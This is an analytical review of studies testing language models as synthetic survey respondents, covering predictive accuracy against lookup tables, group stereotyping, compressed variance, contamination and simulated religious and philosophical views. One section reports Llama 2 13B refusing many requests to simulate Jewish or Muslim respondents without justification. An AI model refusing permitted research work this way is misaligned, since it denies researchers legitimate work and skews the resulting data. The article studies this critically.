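A researcher who already has survey data can guess how a Nigerian woman in her thirties would answer without a language model, by using a table of how such women usually answer. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested whether models could predict answers better than such a table.

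They used ten questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running academic survey of Americans, and 16 from Wave 7 of the WVS, which covered 63 countries. The WVS questions were mostly about economic policy, corruption, immigration, science and petty dishonesty. Two were about religion. One asked how important God is in the person's life, and the other asked whether people depend too much on science and not enough on faith. The WVS persona gave a country, an age group, a sex, a level of education and whether the person lived in a town or the countryside. It did not give a religion, so the model had to infer how devout the person was from the other facts.

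Chen and colleagues built the table from half of the respondents, recording the most common answer for each combination of country, education and age group. They then used this answer as the prediction for everyone with the same combination in the other half. Where a combination had fewer than 20 people, they used the country's most common answer. The American version worked the same way with education, race, sex and political views.

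Chen and colleagues gave each model one persona and one question, and it had to return a single answer. They tested about 90 to 100 people per question, running each twice. The figures below are the shares of people whose exact answer each method predicted.

| Method | American survey | WVS, 63 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 0.589 | 0.388 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.587 | 0.170 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.563 | 0.236 |
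| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.179 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.569 | 0.249 |

On the American questions, three of the four language models came within three percentage points of the table, but none beat it. A logistic regression, a standard statistical model, scored 0.622 using the same facts as the language models. On the WVS, every language model fell far behind. High scores are unlikely there because eleven of the 16 questions have ten possible answers, but Claude Haiku 4.5 was right only 17% of the time, compared with about 15% for random guessing.

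Scoring by exact matches makes the models look worse than they are, because a prediction of 7 counts as a complete miss if the person said 8. The average error on the WVS was 1.83 steps for Llama 3.3 70B and 1.84 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 1.74 for the table. The models were often close on questions where they were seldom exactly right. The table's error might have been even lower if it had predicted each group's median answer, which is better for keeping the average error small.

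The table also had an advantage over the models because it contained real answers from the same countries to the same questions. The comparison is fair where a survey exists, but it is less informative about populations that nobody has surveyed, because Chen and colleagues didn't test a table from a neighbouring country or an older survey.

### Asking for a distribution

In a second version of the test, the prompt asked for the probability that a person with the given profile would choose each option. Chen and colleagues compared the overall simulated and human distributions using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for completely different ones. On the WVS, asking for probabilities instead of single answers lowered the divergence from 0.27 to 0.04 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.29 to 0.05 for Llama 3.3 70B. Of the smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave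 unusable output in this format 40% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B did so 85% of the time.

The improvement makes sense because a model that always returns the most likely answer will never return an opinion held by only a fifth of every group, while a model that states probabilities can give that opinion 20%.

But the comparison pools all 63 countries. A model could match the pooled distribution and still assign the wrong answers to particular countries, so the low divergence does not show that the simulated Egyptians resemble real ones. The Brier score is a better measure of how well the model predicts each person's answers. It adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the person's actual answer, counting the chosen option as 1 and the others as 0, so lower is better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.81 on the WVS, the lookup table scored 0.74, and splitting the probability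 evenly among the options would have scored about 0.85. The model therefore used the profiles to predict answers better than an even split would, but its improvement was only about a third of the table's.

### How much a group explains

Chen and colleagues also measured how strongly a fact about a person, such as their politics or country, predicts their answers. Their measure is η² (eta squared), the share of all variation in answers that lies between groups rather than within them. If everyone in a country gives the same answer and countries differ, η² for country is 1. If all countries have the same average, it is 0. The "stereotyping index" is the model's figure minus the human one:

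Δη² = η²(model) − η²(human)

A positive index means that a person's group predicts their answers better in the simulation than among real people. For single answers on the WVS, the median index ranged from +0.030 for Llama 3.1 8B to +0.136 for Llama 3.3 70B. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a median of +0.107, and its index was clearly above zero in 31 of 32 pairings of a question with a way of grouping people. Larger models had higher indices than smaller ones from the same company.

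The most extreme cases were American. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in real people's attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% in the simulations. They explained about 1.5% of the variation in real people's confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the simulations.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the models caricature groups rather than flatten the differences between them. However, η² also rises when a model understates the variation within groups. Suppose two equally large groups have average answers of 4 and 6, and answers within each have a standard deviation of 2. The variance between groups is 1 and the variance within them is 4, so η² is 1/5, or 0.2. If a model gets both averages right but halves the standard deviation within groups, the variance within them falls to 1 and η² rises to 1/2. The model's stereotyping index would be +0.3, even though it doesn't exaggerate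 the difference between the averages.

Lost variety probably isn't the whole explanation, because the index for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the WVS was still +0.103 when the model gave full distributions, which leave more room for disagreement within a group. The results by country are harder to trust. About 90 people per question were spread over 63 countries, so most countries had only one or two simulated respondents, and chance differences between such small groups make country look more predictive than it is. Chen and colleagues took the human figures from the full survey, where this hardly matters, and describe no correction for the simulated figures.

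### Choosing which group to target

Companies and public bodies often use surveys to find out which group to address. Chen and colleagues worked out what would happen if these organisations used synthetic respondents instead. For each question, they calculated the share of each group that answered at the high end of the scale, which group had the largest share, and the gap between the largest and smallest shares.

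With single answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, the median gap was 2.3 times the real one on the American survey and 2.5 times on the WVS. The simulated top group was wrong in 50% of the American cases and 72% of the WVS cases. Some of these mistakes would matter little, because in those cases all the groups answer alike.

Simulating a division that doesn't exist is a more serious error. In 28% of the WVS cases, real groups were within 10 percentage points of each other, but the model put them at least 25 points apart. The share was as high as 41% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B. One question was whether the government should take more responsibility for providing for everyone, or people should take more responsibility for providing for themselves. Real people with different levels of education differed by less than 5 points, while simulated people differed by 74. A ministry that relied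 on the simulation would prepare for a nonexistent conflict between more and less educated citizens.

A gap of this kind can appear even if the simulated averages are nearly right. Suppose two groups really average 5.4 and 5.6 on a ten-point scale, with wide disagreement in both. A model that answers 5 for everyone in the first group and 6 for everyone in the second is off by less than half a point on each average. But if the high end starts at 6, the simulated share at the high end is 0% in the first group and 100% in the second. The cause of the gap matters to anyone trying to fix the model, but not to someone deciding whom to target, since the wrong answer is the same either way.

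### Life satisfaction in 64 countries

More detailed personas don't automatically solve the problem. In *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) gave four models up to 46 facts per person about 64,000 WVS respondents, 1,000 from each of 64 countries. These facts included income, health, perceived freedom, trust in institutions, religion, the importance of God and attendance at services. The models then predicted how satisfied each person was with life.

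The models' average error ranged from 1.57 points for GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B to 1.80 for Gemma 3 27B. A linear regression fitted to other respondents' answers had an average error of 1.37. The prompt asked for a score from 0 to 10, while the WVS scale starts at 1, which may have added a little to the models' error. All the methods, especially the language models, did worst on the least satisfied people.

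The models made countries look too similar. In the survey, after adjusting for personal circumstances, countries' satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 above it. The models' estimates mostly fell within half a point of the United States. They missed the unusually high satisfaction of Mexicans, Colombians and Peruvians, and made Ethiopians, Iraqis and Zimbabweans look only slightly less satisfied than average. Errors tended to be larger in countries with lower incomes and less internet access.

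The models also overstated how much education matters for satisfaction and understated how much income and perceived freedom do. Pataranutaporn and colleagues think that models follow what people write about a good life more than what surveys find. To test this, they told models that one invented experience, such as hearing unicorn voices, raised satisfaction and that another, such as having a dinosaur companion, lowered it. They then asked about experiences whose wording fell between the two. Three of the four models gave in-between predictions, although they had been told nothing about those experiences. This shows that models extend claims to similar-sounding things, but it is only indirect evidence about why they overrate education.

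*Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (Powdthavee, 2026) repeated the exercise with 93,901 people and six newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. For each step up a ten-step income ladder, average satisfaction rose by 0.22 points in the survey and by 0.24 to 0.28 points in the simulations. Within income groups, the spread ratio was between 0.40 and 0.76. As in the survey, the models' answers still varied most among the poor.

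Iraq shows how survey errors can make a model look less accurate than it is. For many Iraqi respondents, the recorded income step was nearly identical to the satisfaction score. Powdthavee left Iraq out of the main comparison of countries because this pattern made it such an outlier. A simulation that failed to reproduce the pattern may have been more accurate than the survey data.

### Right averages and wrong groups

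Average error is a poor measure of whether a model predicts which groups differ from one another. *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) measured the two separately. It divided WVS respondents from five countries into up to 687 groups by country, survey wave, sex, age, education, employment and marital status. Models answered questions on behalf of each group about happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust in other people.

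Their accuracy score is the average of Liu and colleagues' measure across groups, so 1 means a perfect match. Their structure score is the rank correlation between the real and simulated distances for every pair of groups, with negative values counted as zero. For example, if retired widows and young unmarried men are far apart on religious attendance in the survey, and two groups of married workers are close together, the simulation should have the same pattern.

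Over 164 runs, the median accuracy was 0.83 and the median structure was 0.06. The models ranged from small free ones to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, and many runs used versions further trained on German or Mexican survey answers. A rule that gave every group the same average answer had an accuracy of 0.85 to 0.92, depending on the question, and matched or beat the models' accuracy in 157 of the 164 runs.

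Among 52 runs with newer models that had no such extra training, 43 made groups too similar. The other nine made them too different, and all nine concerned religious attendance or trust. Only one of these nine had a structure score above 0.1. Some models treated a person's circumstances as strong predictors of how often they go to services, but were mostly wrong about which circumstances matter. The tests covered only five countries and used English prompts, which limits how far the results generalize, but they suggest that strong religious differences in simulated data may not mean the model understands religion.

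### A high score in Chile

*Population Fidelity* suggests that a score of 0.83 is unimpressive, and *Emulating Public Opinion* (González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas, 2025) shows that even 0.94 can mean very little. In the second study, four models answered 16 questions as 1,482 people whom a Chilean research centre had interviewed face to face in 2024. The personas gave region, age, sex, education, occupation and similar facts, and one version added political interest and ideology.

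Three of the models gave the right answer for 94% of people on trust in political parties, and two of them were right for 89% on trust in Congress. The models did much worse on questions about the economy and democracy. In a pilot on the state of the economy, 13 models were right between 44% and 55% of the time.

The other published scores suggest that the models did so well on parties by giving every Chilean the same answer. Besides accuracy, the study reports precision, averaged over the answer categories and weighted by how many people chose each. If 94% of people give one answer and a model gives that answer for everybody, its accuracy and its precision on that answer are both 0.94. That answer has a weight of 0.94 and the others contribute nothing, so the average precision is 0.94 × 0.94, or about 0.88. The study reports 0.883 for all three models, which agrees within rounding. A lookup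 table that always returned the most common answer would have scored as well. The same calculation reproduces the scores of the two GPT models on Congress.

This result has some value because the model correctly reflects that hardly any Chileans trust their political parties. But it could have done this without the personas, and the score is not evidence that it can tell one Chilean from another. None of the 15 best results came from the one question about a religious institution, which asked about trust in the Catholic Church.

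### Why the studies disagree

These studies seem to disagree on whether models exaggerate or shrink the differences between groups, partly because they ask about different topics. In da Silva and colleagues' data, every run shrank group differences on happiness and political ideology, and models exaggerated differences only on attendance and trust. People write a lot about which groups are religious or which voters distrust banks, and perhaps much less about how satisfied Peruvians are. That could explain the pattern, but none of the studies tested it.

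The two studies also measure different things. Pataranutaporn and colleagues compared the differences between countries that remained after adjusting for income, health and dozens of other facts. Chen and colleagues measured how much of the variation in answers a group explains without such adjustments, and their measure rises when simulated people in a group agree too much. If a model shrank the differences between countries but shrank the disagreement within them even more, the two studies would report opposite errors from the same answers.

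The choice of baseline matters at least as much. González-Bustamante and colleagues could describe their results on trust as excellent because they did not compare them with the predictions of a simple rule.

### Survey results in the training data

The survey results may also be in the models' training data. Wave 7 of the WVS ended in 2022, and its data, reports and press coverage are online. A model trained later could have learned from them that most people in a country call God very important in their lives, and repeat this when asked to answer for someone there. It would score well on that country even if it couldn't predict the answers of a population that nobody has surveyed.

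Chen and colleagues accept that their surveys may be in the training data, but argue that this would help models match overall distributions and would not explain the models' failures on individuals. The argument is sound, and it means the models' best results, the distributions they were asked for, are the most open to doubt. Pataranutaporn and colleagues write that their models never had access to the respondents' answers. But the WVS publishes its data, and outsiders cannot inspect everything a company trains on, so they can be sure only that the prompts did not include the answers.

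A cleaner test uses a survey conducted after the model's release. The Chilean study comes close to this with GPT-4o mini, since it used a version from July 2024 and the interviews began that August. But the same research centre has surveyed Chileans since 1986, and a model could have learned from earlier rounds that they distrust parties. In the first American vote simulations, GPT-3's estimate was furthest off for 2020, the only one of the three elections held after its training text ended, though a single election is weak evidence. The most informative test would use new questions in a country with few published surveys. Few researchers have run one because it requires new fieldwork, which simulation is meant to avoid.

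### What a better prompt can repair

Several studies have tried to improve simulations by changing the prompt. Asking for a distribution has worked best so far, at least for overall totals. Another option is to ask in the local language.

*LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), the broadest test of how prompt language affects answers, reports how ten models answered 63 questions from the WVS and from a survey designed by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede. Native speakers corrected the translations into ten languages besides English. Some prompts also named a culture to answer for. Both language and culture changed the answers, but naming the culture brought them closer to people's real answers than translating the question did. Doing both worked no better than naming the culture in English.

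The models' answers stayed closest to the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan, whatever the prompt. The models, including those from outside the West, mostly gave neutral answers but took progressive positions on topics such as social tolerance. Tao and colleagues had also found that naming a country corrected only part of the bias.

The result on language conflicts with Liu and colleagues' finding that translation helped about as much as naming the country and that doing both helped most. Their prompts asked for a percentage for each option, while the ten models here had to pick one option. This could explain the difference, because a slight shift in opinion changes a percentage but may not change the top choice. Older studies also disagree. According to *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein tested earlier models in 13 languages and found that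 the language changed the answers without moving them towards its speakers' values, while a later study with 25 languages did find a correspondence between answers and speakers' values. Translation is worth trying, but asking a question in Arabic won't necessarily produce the views of Arabs.

Supplying a missing fact can help too. Pataranutaporn and colleagues told Claude 3.5 Haiku that people in sub-Saharan Africa tend to be less satisfied with their lives than people elsewhere. Its predictions for Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe moved closer to the survey results but didn't match them. Its predictions also changed for places the sentence didn't mention, including Latin America. A researcher could write such a sentence only after someone had surveyed the region.

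The order of the options still affects a model's answers when the model has a persona. When Chen and colleagues reversed the order on the WVS questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed 14% of its answers and Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 23%.

A prompt that improves one kind of fidelity can reduce another. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, had three models predict the answers of 340 Americans to two questions about vaccines. They varied where the persona mentioned the person's party and whether the prompt read like a casual description or a formal survey record. They measured individual agreement with weighted kappa, which penalises large misses more than small ones and is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

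On confidence in the government's oversight of vaccine safety, the formal style raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's kappa by 0.046 on average, but it also increased the Wasserstein distance from the real distribution by 0.036 steps on a three-point scale. The increase was small, but the same style reduced the distance for the other two models. Kappa can rise even when errors do not shrink because it also depends on how widely the predictions vary. Here, the model's squared error rose slightly. Choosing the prompt by its kappa would have made the simulated population less realistic.

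The choice of model mattered more than the style of the prompt. About 4% of the 340 people disagreed that vaccines are safe. With the basic prompt, GPT-5.4-mini predicted that nobody would, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted that 34% would. When Huang and Lee repeated this prompt one to two months later, GPT-5.4-mini's predicted distribution on that question was 0.085 steps closer to the real one, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's was 0.044 steps further away.

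## Simulated answers about God, the afterlife and other metaphysical questions

The World Values Survey asks people how important God is in their lives, on a scale from 1 to 10. In Wave 7, the average answer was 2.8 in China and 6.7 in the United States. More than half of Chinese respondents chose 1, and 39% of Americans chose 10. Few questions separate countries so sharply, which is one reason Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) used this one in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* to test whether models can tell populations apart. But even the human figures are hard to interpret, because a question about God suits some religions much better than others.

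### What a question about God can miss

China does not allow the Pew Research Center to run surveys there, so Pew's *Measuring Religion in China* (2023) draws on surveys by Chinese universities. In 2018, only 10% of Chinese adults named a religion when asked about their religious belief, including 4% who named Buddhism. Yet 33% said they believed in Buddha or a bodhisattva (an enlightened being to whom many Buddhists pray), and 47% believed in fengshui, the practice of arranging objects and spaces to promote harmony. 62% cared at least somewhat whether special occasions fell on an auspicious day, and 75% had visited a relative's grave in the past year. The religious share of the population ranges from under 10% to over 50%, depending on the measure.

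Part of the gap comes from translation. The usual Chinese word for religion, *zongjiao*, refers to organised religion, and the government recognises five: Buddhism, Taoism, Islam, Catholicism and Protestantism. Most people regard offerings to ancestors and festivals for local gods as custom. The Japanese and Korean words for religion are similarly narrow. A Chinese woman who burns incense at her father's grave and asks him for help can therefore truthfully tell an interviewer that religion is not important in her life.

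In the World Values Survey (WVS), 3% of people in mainland China call religion very important, compared with 5% in Japan, 10% in South Korea and a median of 48% across 32 large countries and territories. Pew Research Center notes that scholars doubt whether these answers are directly comparable. In the Chinese version of another WVS question, about which qualities children should learn at home, "religious faith" becomes "devout religious belief", which only 1% of people chose. The Chinese government also restricts religion heavily, which gives some believers a reason to hide their faith from an interviewer.

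Pew's earlier estimate combined identity, belief and practice, and counted 52% of Chinese people as having no religion. China Christian Daily's *Pew Revises Method for Measuring Religion in China* (2025) reports that Pew has since switched to a single question about *zongjiao*, because the answers are easier to compare with those from other countries and more consistent over time.

Questions about the afterlife have a similar problem. In the American survey by Smith and colleagues, 84% of Hindus believed in a soul, but only 48% believed in a heaven of eternal reward. The survey described hell as a place of eternal punishment for people who led bad lives and died "without being sorry", and 43% of Buddhists and 42% of Hindus believed in it. Many Hindus and Buddhists believe in rebirth, and in their traditions neither reward nor punishment has to last forever. Some of those who answered no may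 have been rejecting a Christian description of the afterlife rather than the afterlife itself.

Survey data can therefore show only whether a model reproduces people's answers to a particular question. A model that simulates the woman with the incense as indifferent to religion may match her survey answer, but it would badly mislead a city government that wanted to know how she would react to moving the cemetery.

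When simulating a Chinese woman who makes offerings to her ancestors, a model given the question in English may count those offerings as "religion" and answer that religion matters a good deal to her. This would count as an error against a survey that asked about *zongjiao*, a Chinese word for religion that usually refers to organized faiths, even though the answer describes her life quite well. A fairer test would give the model the question in the survey's original wording and ask about practices as well as God.

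### One question in three countries

Czolgowski and Iyasele tested whether a model simulates the people of its own country best. They used three small models with freely downloadable weights: Google's Gemma3-12B, Bielik-11B from the Polish project SpeakLeash, and Qwen3-4B from the Chinese company Alibaba. (The number before each "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.) Wave 7 did not cover Poland, so they used Slovakia instead.

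Each persona combined a country, a sex, one of four age groups and one of three levels of education. Of the 72 possible combinations, nine had fewer than ten real respondents, which left 63 personas: 23 Chinese, 23 Slovak and 17 American. Each model answered the God question 100 times for each persona. Czolgowski and Iyasele measured the Wasserstein distance between these answers and those of the real respondents who fit that persona.

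One persona was an American man aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education. Among real men in this group, 37% answered 10, and the rest were spread widely over the scale. Bielik answered 5 about 90% of the time. If it had always answered 5, the men at 10, each five steps away, would have added 0.37 × 5 = 1.85 steps to the distance. The actual distance was about 3.3 steps, so the men elsewhere on the scale account for most of the remaining 1.4 or so. An answer of 5 is a compromise that describes neither the devout men nor those for whom God doesn't matter at all.

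The table shows the average distance for each country, in scale steps. Czolgowski and Iyasele divide their distances by 9, the length of the scale, so their figures have been multiplied by 9 here.

| Model and its origin | China | Slovakia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B (Poland) | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Gemma3-12B (United States) | 1.8 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-4B (China) | 3.9 | 2.6 | 3.1 |

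None of the models did best on its own country. Bielik and Gemma both came closest to China, but Czolgowski and Iyasele warn against reading this as cultural understanding. Chinese answers bunch together at the bottom of the scale, and a narrow target of this kind is easier to match than the divided American one. A simple rule confirms this. If a model answered 1 for every Chinese person, its distance would be the average answer minus 1, which is 2.8 − 1 = 1.8 steps. Gemma did no better than this, and Bielik did only slightly better. (The comparison is approximate, because the models' scores give each persona equal weight, however many people it represents.)

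Qwen's result for China was the worst of the nine. It gave mostly high answers even for Chinese personas, although most of the real people chose 1 or a number close to it. Czolgowski and Iyasele attribute this to training on human preferences, because raters may find a moderately positive answer about God safer or more polite than "not at all important". Such training could well have this effect, but they did not compare Qwen with a version from before it. Size is another possible explanation, since Qwen is about a third as large as the other two models and may make less use of the persona. The result shows that a model built in China is not necessarily good at simulating Chinese people. Similarly, Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's default answers were far from Chinese opinion.

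The paper describes Gemma as answering 7 for nearly every persona in all three countries, but reports that its answers are only 1.8 steps from the Chinese answers. A model that answered 7 that often would be at least 7 − 2.8 = 4.2 steps away. Either the description or the score must be wrong, so Gemma's figures are less trustworthy than the others.

### What fine-tuning changed

Czolgowski and Iyasele next tried to correct Bielik and Qwen with fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small set of examples. For each model, they picked the five personas it simulated worst and trained it on how such people usually answer WVS questions. They left out every question about religion so that the model could not memorise the right answer about God. For Bielik, the training used 1,180 examples and took less than 14 minutes on one graphics processor.

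Before the training, the five personas Bielik simulated worst were all Americans between 18 and 64, and four were men. After the training, its average distance from these groups fell from about 3.1 steps to 2.6, and all five improved. Slovak personas, which the training had not targeted, mostly improved too. But 20 of the 23 Chinese personas got worse, and the average distance for all 23 rose by 0.7 steps. For Chinese men aged 65 or over with little education, the distance rose from roughly 1.1 steps to 4.0. After the training, the five worst personas were all Chinese, and four were at least 65.

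The average change across the 58 personas that the training had not targeted was small and not statistically significant. Anyone who checked only this average would have concluded that the fine-tuning was harmless.

Qwen's five worst personas were all groups of Chinese men, and the fine-tuning made four of them worse. It also worsened 16 of the 18 other Chinese personas but improved 15 of the 17 American ones.

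Czolgowski and Iyasele believe that Bielik learned something about how certain Americans think and applied it to a new question. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that the training made Bielik give higher numbers for everyone it simulates. This would make its answers more accurate for Americans and Slovaks, whose averages are fairly high, and less accurate for the Chinese. Qwen's results follow the same pattern even though its training examples came from secular Chinese men. The paper plots answers before and after training for one Chinese persona, and they moved further up the scale. Researchers could test the two explanations by fine-tuning Bielik on the same answers matched to the wrong questions. If its simulated Americans still became more accurate, the training would have taught it little about Americans.

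The examples also contained only each group's most common answer, so the models could hardly have learned from them how much the people in a group disagree.

The study used one question, one wording of the prompt and three countries, none of them in Africa, South Asia or the Middle East. Some personas represent barely more than ten real people. All three models are small enough to run on a single processor, and larger ones may distinguish better between a retired Chinese farmer and a young American. But the finding about averages doesn't depend on model size. Any correction that shifts all answers in one direction can make them more accurate for one population and less accurate for another.

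### The nearest people in Asian surveys

It takes more than one question to show whose religious outlook a model's answers match overall. *Sometimes the Model doth preach* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2025) used whole questionnaires from three Pew surveys about religion, identity and tolerance. The surveys covered almost 30,000 people in India, about 10,000 in East Asian societies and Vietnam, and about 13,000 in South and South-East Asia.

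They gave the questions in English to ten versions of the Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, none larger than 9 billion parameters, without assigning a persona. They then looked for the real people whose answers were most like each model's. They measured similarity by Hamming distance, the share of questions on which two sets of answers differ. This measure ignores the order of the options, so "agree" is as far from "strongly agree" as from "strongly disagree".

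For each model, Shankar and colleagues found the most common age group, religion, sex and other traits among the 1,000 nearest people in India, or the 100 nearest elsewhere, and called the result the model's profile. In India, nearly all the models had the same profile: a married Hindu man from the General caste category, aged 35 to 44, with a high-school education, living in the rural north. The profiles were Muslim in Indonesia and Malaysia, and Buddhist in Japan, Taiwan, Vietnam, Cambodia and Sri Lanka.

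Shankar and colleagues see a risk that models will promote the outlook of one dominant group and undermine the outlooks of minorities. The profiles are weak evidence for this, because they partly reflect who took the survey. About four in five Indians are Hindu. If a model's answers had nothing to do with religion, about four in five of its nearest respondents would still be Hindu, and its profile would be Hindu too. Shankar and colleagues recognise this problem, attributing the female profile in Vietnam to the larger number of women in that sample, and say the profiles should be used only to compare models with one another.

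A profile also combines traits that may not occur together. The most common region, age group and education level among the nearest 1,000 people could each come from a largely different set of people, so few real villagers may fit the whole description.

South Korea is more informative because group size can't explain the result. Most survey respondents there reported no religion, but the models' profile was Buddhist and over 60. Finding out whether this happens elsewhere would require comparing each group's share of the respondents nearest the model with its share of the full sample. In an Indian sample that was 80% Hindu, for example, the model would lean towards Hindus if they made up 90% of the nearest respondents and away from them if they made up 70%, but the profile would be Hindu in both cases.

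### Telling a model the person's religion

Shankar and colleagues also tested whether naming a religion in the prompt changes a model's answers. They used the Indian survey and two small versions of Llama 3.2, each with 3 billion parameters. The prompt gave the religion in one of three ways: as the answer to a multiple-choice question, as a short description of the person, or as a direct instruction to answer like a member of the group. For each religion, they measured the average distance between the model's answers and those of all survey respondents who belonged to that religion.

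The distances barely changed. When the models explained their choices, they changed their language, for example by using Arabic greetings when they played a Muslim, but their opinions stayed mostly the same. Readers could easily mistake these answers for a Muslim respondent's, because they notice the style first.

Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues (2025) got a more encouraging result in *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs*. They tested nine models on data from Debate.org, a website where people took sides on propositions such as "There is a god". The models predicted whether a user would agree with a proposition, given either no information about the user, personal details including religion and politics, the user's earlier positions, or both the details and the positions.

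Religious beliefs were the easiest category to predict, and personal details improved those predictions considerably. For politics, religion and society, the user's earlier positions helped comparatively little once the model had these details. This makes sense for a proposition such as "There is a god", because a label like "atheist" nearly determines the answer. The result is weaker evidence of whether a model can predict disagreements between people with the same label, such as two Catholics with different views on hell.

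Model size may explain much of the difference between the two studies. Malone and colleagues score predictions with the F1 measure, on which guessing scores about 50 out of 100. Averaged over all topics, personal details raised the score of Phi 4, a model with 14 billion parameters, from 52.5 to 60.0. For one of the Llama models that Shankar and colleagues used, the score rose only from 50.9 to 52.5. The studies also simulated different people. Debate.org users chose to argue online in English, and their labels may predict their opinions better than Indian villagers' labels do.

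A third study, *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026), reported accuracy separately for each religion. Two models answered 31 WVS questions for each American respondent, first without a persona and then with one that gave the respondent's religion and seven other facts. The personas made almost no difference overall. Llama-2-13B matched 37.0% of people's answers without them and 36.6% with them, while Qwen3-4B matched 39.1% without and 39.8% with. Random guessing would have matched 27.3%.

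The study included only 27 Buddhists, 16 Muslims and 14 Hindus. With personas, Llama got better on Buddhists and worse on Hindus, while Qwen did the reverse. Qwen's score for Hindus rose from 41.2% to 42.9%, but 14 people answering 31 questions give at most 434 answers, so the gain was about seven answers. With so few Hindus, the study can't show whether models simulate American Hindus well or badly.

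It also covers little metaphysics. Its questions are mainly about trust in institutions, immigration and politics. A few are about religion, such as how often the person attends services, but none is about whether God or an afterlife exists.

The study labels its largest group, 1,068 people or nearly half the sample, "atheist". This can't be right, given that 83% of American adults believe in God or a universal spirit. The label probably covers everyone without a denomination. Smith and colleagues found that 69% of Americans who call their religion "nothing in particular" believe in God or a universal spirit, whereas few atheists do. A model given the wrong label for a persona could therefore follow its instructions perfectly and still be wrong about whether most of these people believe in God.

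### When models refused to play believers

Some earlier models refused to take on the personas of certain believers. In *Divine LLaMAs*, Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2024) asked seven models what emotion a person would feel in 7,586 situations, such as the death of a grandmother. The personas were devout, practising and cultural versions of Jews, Catholics, Protestants, Muslims, Buddhists and Hindus, plus one non-religious person.

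Meta's Llama 2 13B refused 56% of the requests to answer as a Jew and 32% of those to answer as a Muslim. The refusal rates were below 10% for Christians and Hindus, and close to zero for non-religious people. Nothing in the situations justified this. The most likely reason is that safety training had taught the model to treat any mention of certain groups as a warning sign.

When a model refuses to answer as a simulated respondent, the survey is missing that answer. If it refuses to simulate half of the Jewish respondents and none of the non-religious ones, the simulated population becomes less Jewish than the real one. Refusals may also depend on the question, which would bias the remaining answers too.

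Other models of the time mostly did not have this problem. Llama 3 8B refused about 8% of requests to play a Jew and 7% of those to play a Muslim, while Llama 3 70B, Mistral's model and GPT-4o almost never refused. In 2026, Czolgowski and Iyasele received a valid number for all 31,500 of their requests about God, though choosing a number is an easier request than describing someone's feelings.

Every model in the study readily attributed compassion to Buddhists, whatever the situation. Llama 2 often gave *ahimsa* as a Hindu's emotion, although it is the principle of non-violence and not an emotion. Llama 3 more often gave *krodha*, or wrath. Hindus' feelings did not change between the two versions, so these answers reflect the words each model associates with Hinduism more than what Hindus feel. GPT-4o used almost no religious vocabulary and, except for Buddhists, differentiated little between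 religions. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues did not compare the models' answers with the feelings of real believers in the same situations, so their study documents stereotypes but can't measure how accurate they are.

### Simulated philosophers

Professional philosophers are a useful test for metaphysical questions because they have thought about them at length and still disagree. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (*Can Machines Philosophize?*, 2025) used GPT-3.5 to simulate 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science who had answered an earlier survey on scientific realism, the view that science describes the world as it really is. Its main rival is instrumentalism, which treats theories as tools for prediction. Participants rated 30 statements, such as "Electrons exist", from 0 for completely wrong to 100 for exactly right.

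The physicist personas included only field, type of research and years of experience, while the philosopher personas included a stated position in the debate. Across all 30 statements, the simulated averages differed from the human ones by a mean of 8.4 points for physicists and 8.9 points for philosophers. The largest gap was almost 25 points. Unlike most other tests, this one rules out the possibility that the model learned the results in training, because GPT-3.5 came out before the survey.

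The spread of the answers was much less realistic. On average, the standard deviation of the simulated answers was 14.7 points smaller than the human one for physicists and 12.2 points smaller for philosophers. Answers spread evenly across the whole scale would have a standard deviation of about 29. Real participants' answers often spread out this way or crowded towards one end, while the simulated answers formed a bell-shaped cluster. As a result, a group that was deeply divided over a statement could appear to be in mild agreement about it.

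Pizzochero and Dellaferrera also found the simulated participants more coherent than the human ones. Their coherence score runs from 0 to 50 and is higher when a person's ratings vary less across the statements for and against realism, after reversing the ratings of those against it. GPT-3.5 scored 7.7 points higher than the physicists and 5.0 points higher than the philosophers. But someone who rated every statement 50, the midpoint, would get a perfect score without holding any view, so some of the model's coherence may reflect caution. The model also rated all 30 statements in a single reply, which made it easy to keep later answers consistent with earlier ones.

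*The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers* (Shi and Haupt, 2026) compared philosophers simulated by seven language models with 277 real professional philosophers. A simulated philosopher's view on one question predicted their views on others far better than it did among real philosophers. Suppose that real philosophers who believe in God are somewhat more likely than others to believe in an immaterial mind. In an over-correlated simulation, nearly all the believers would accept the immaterial mind and nearly all the atheists would reject it. The share of philosophers who hold each view could still be right.

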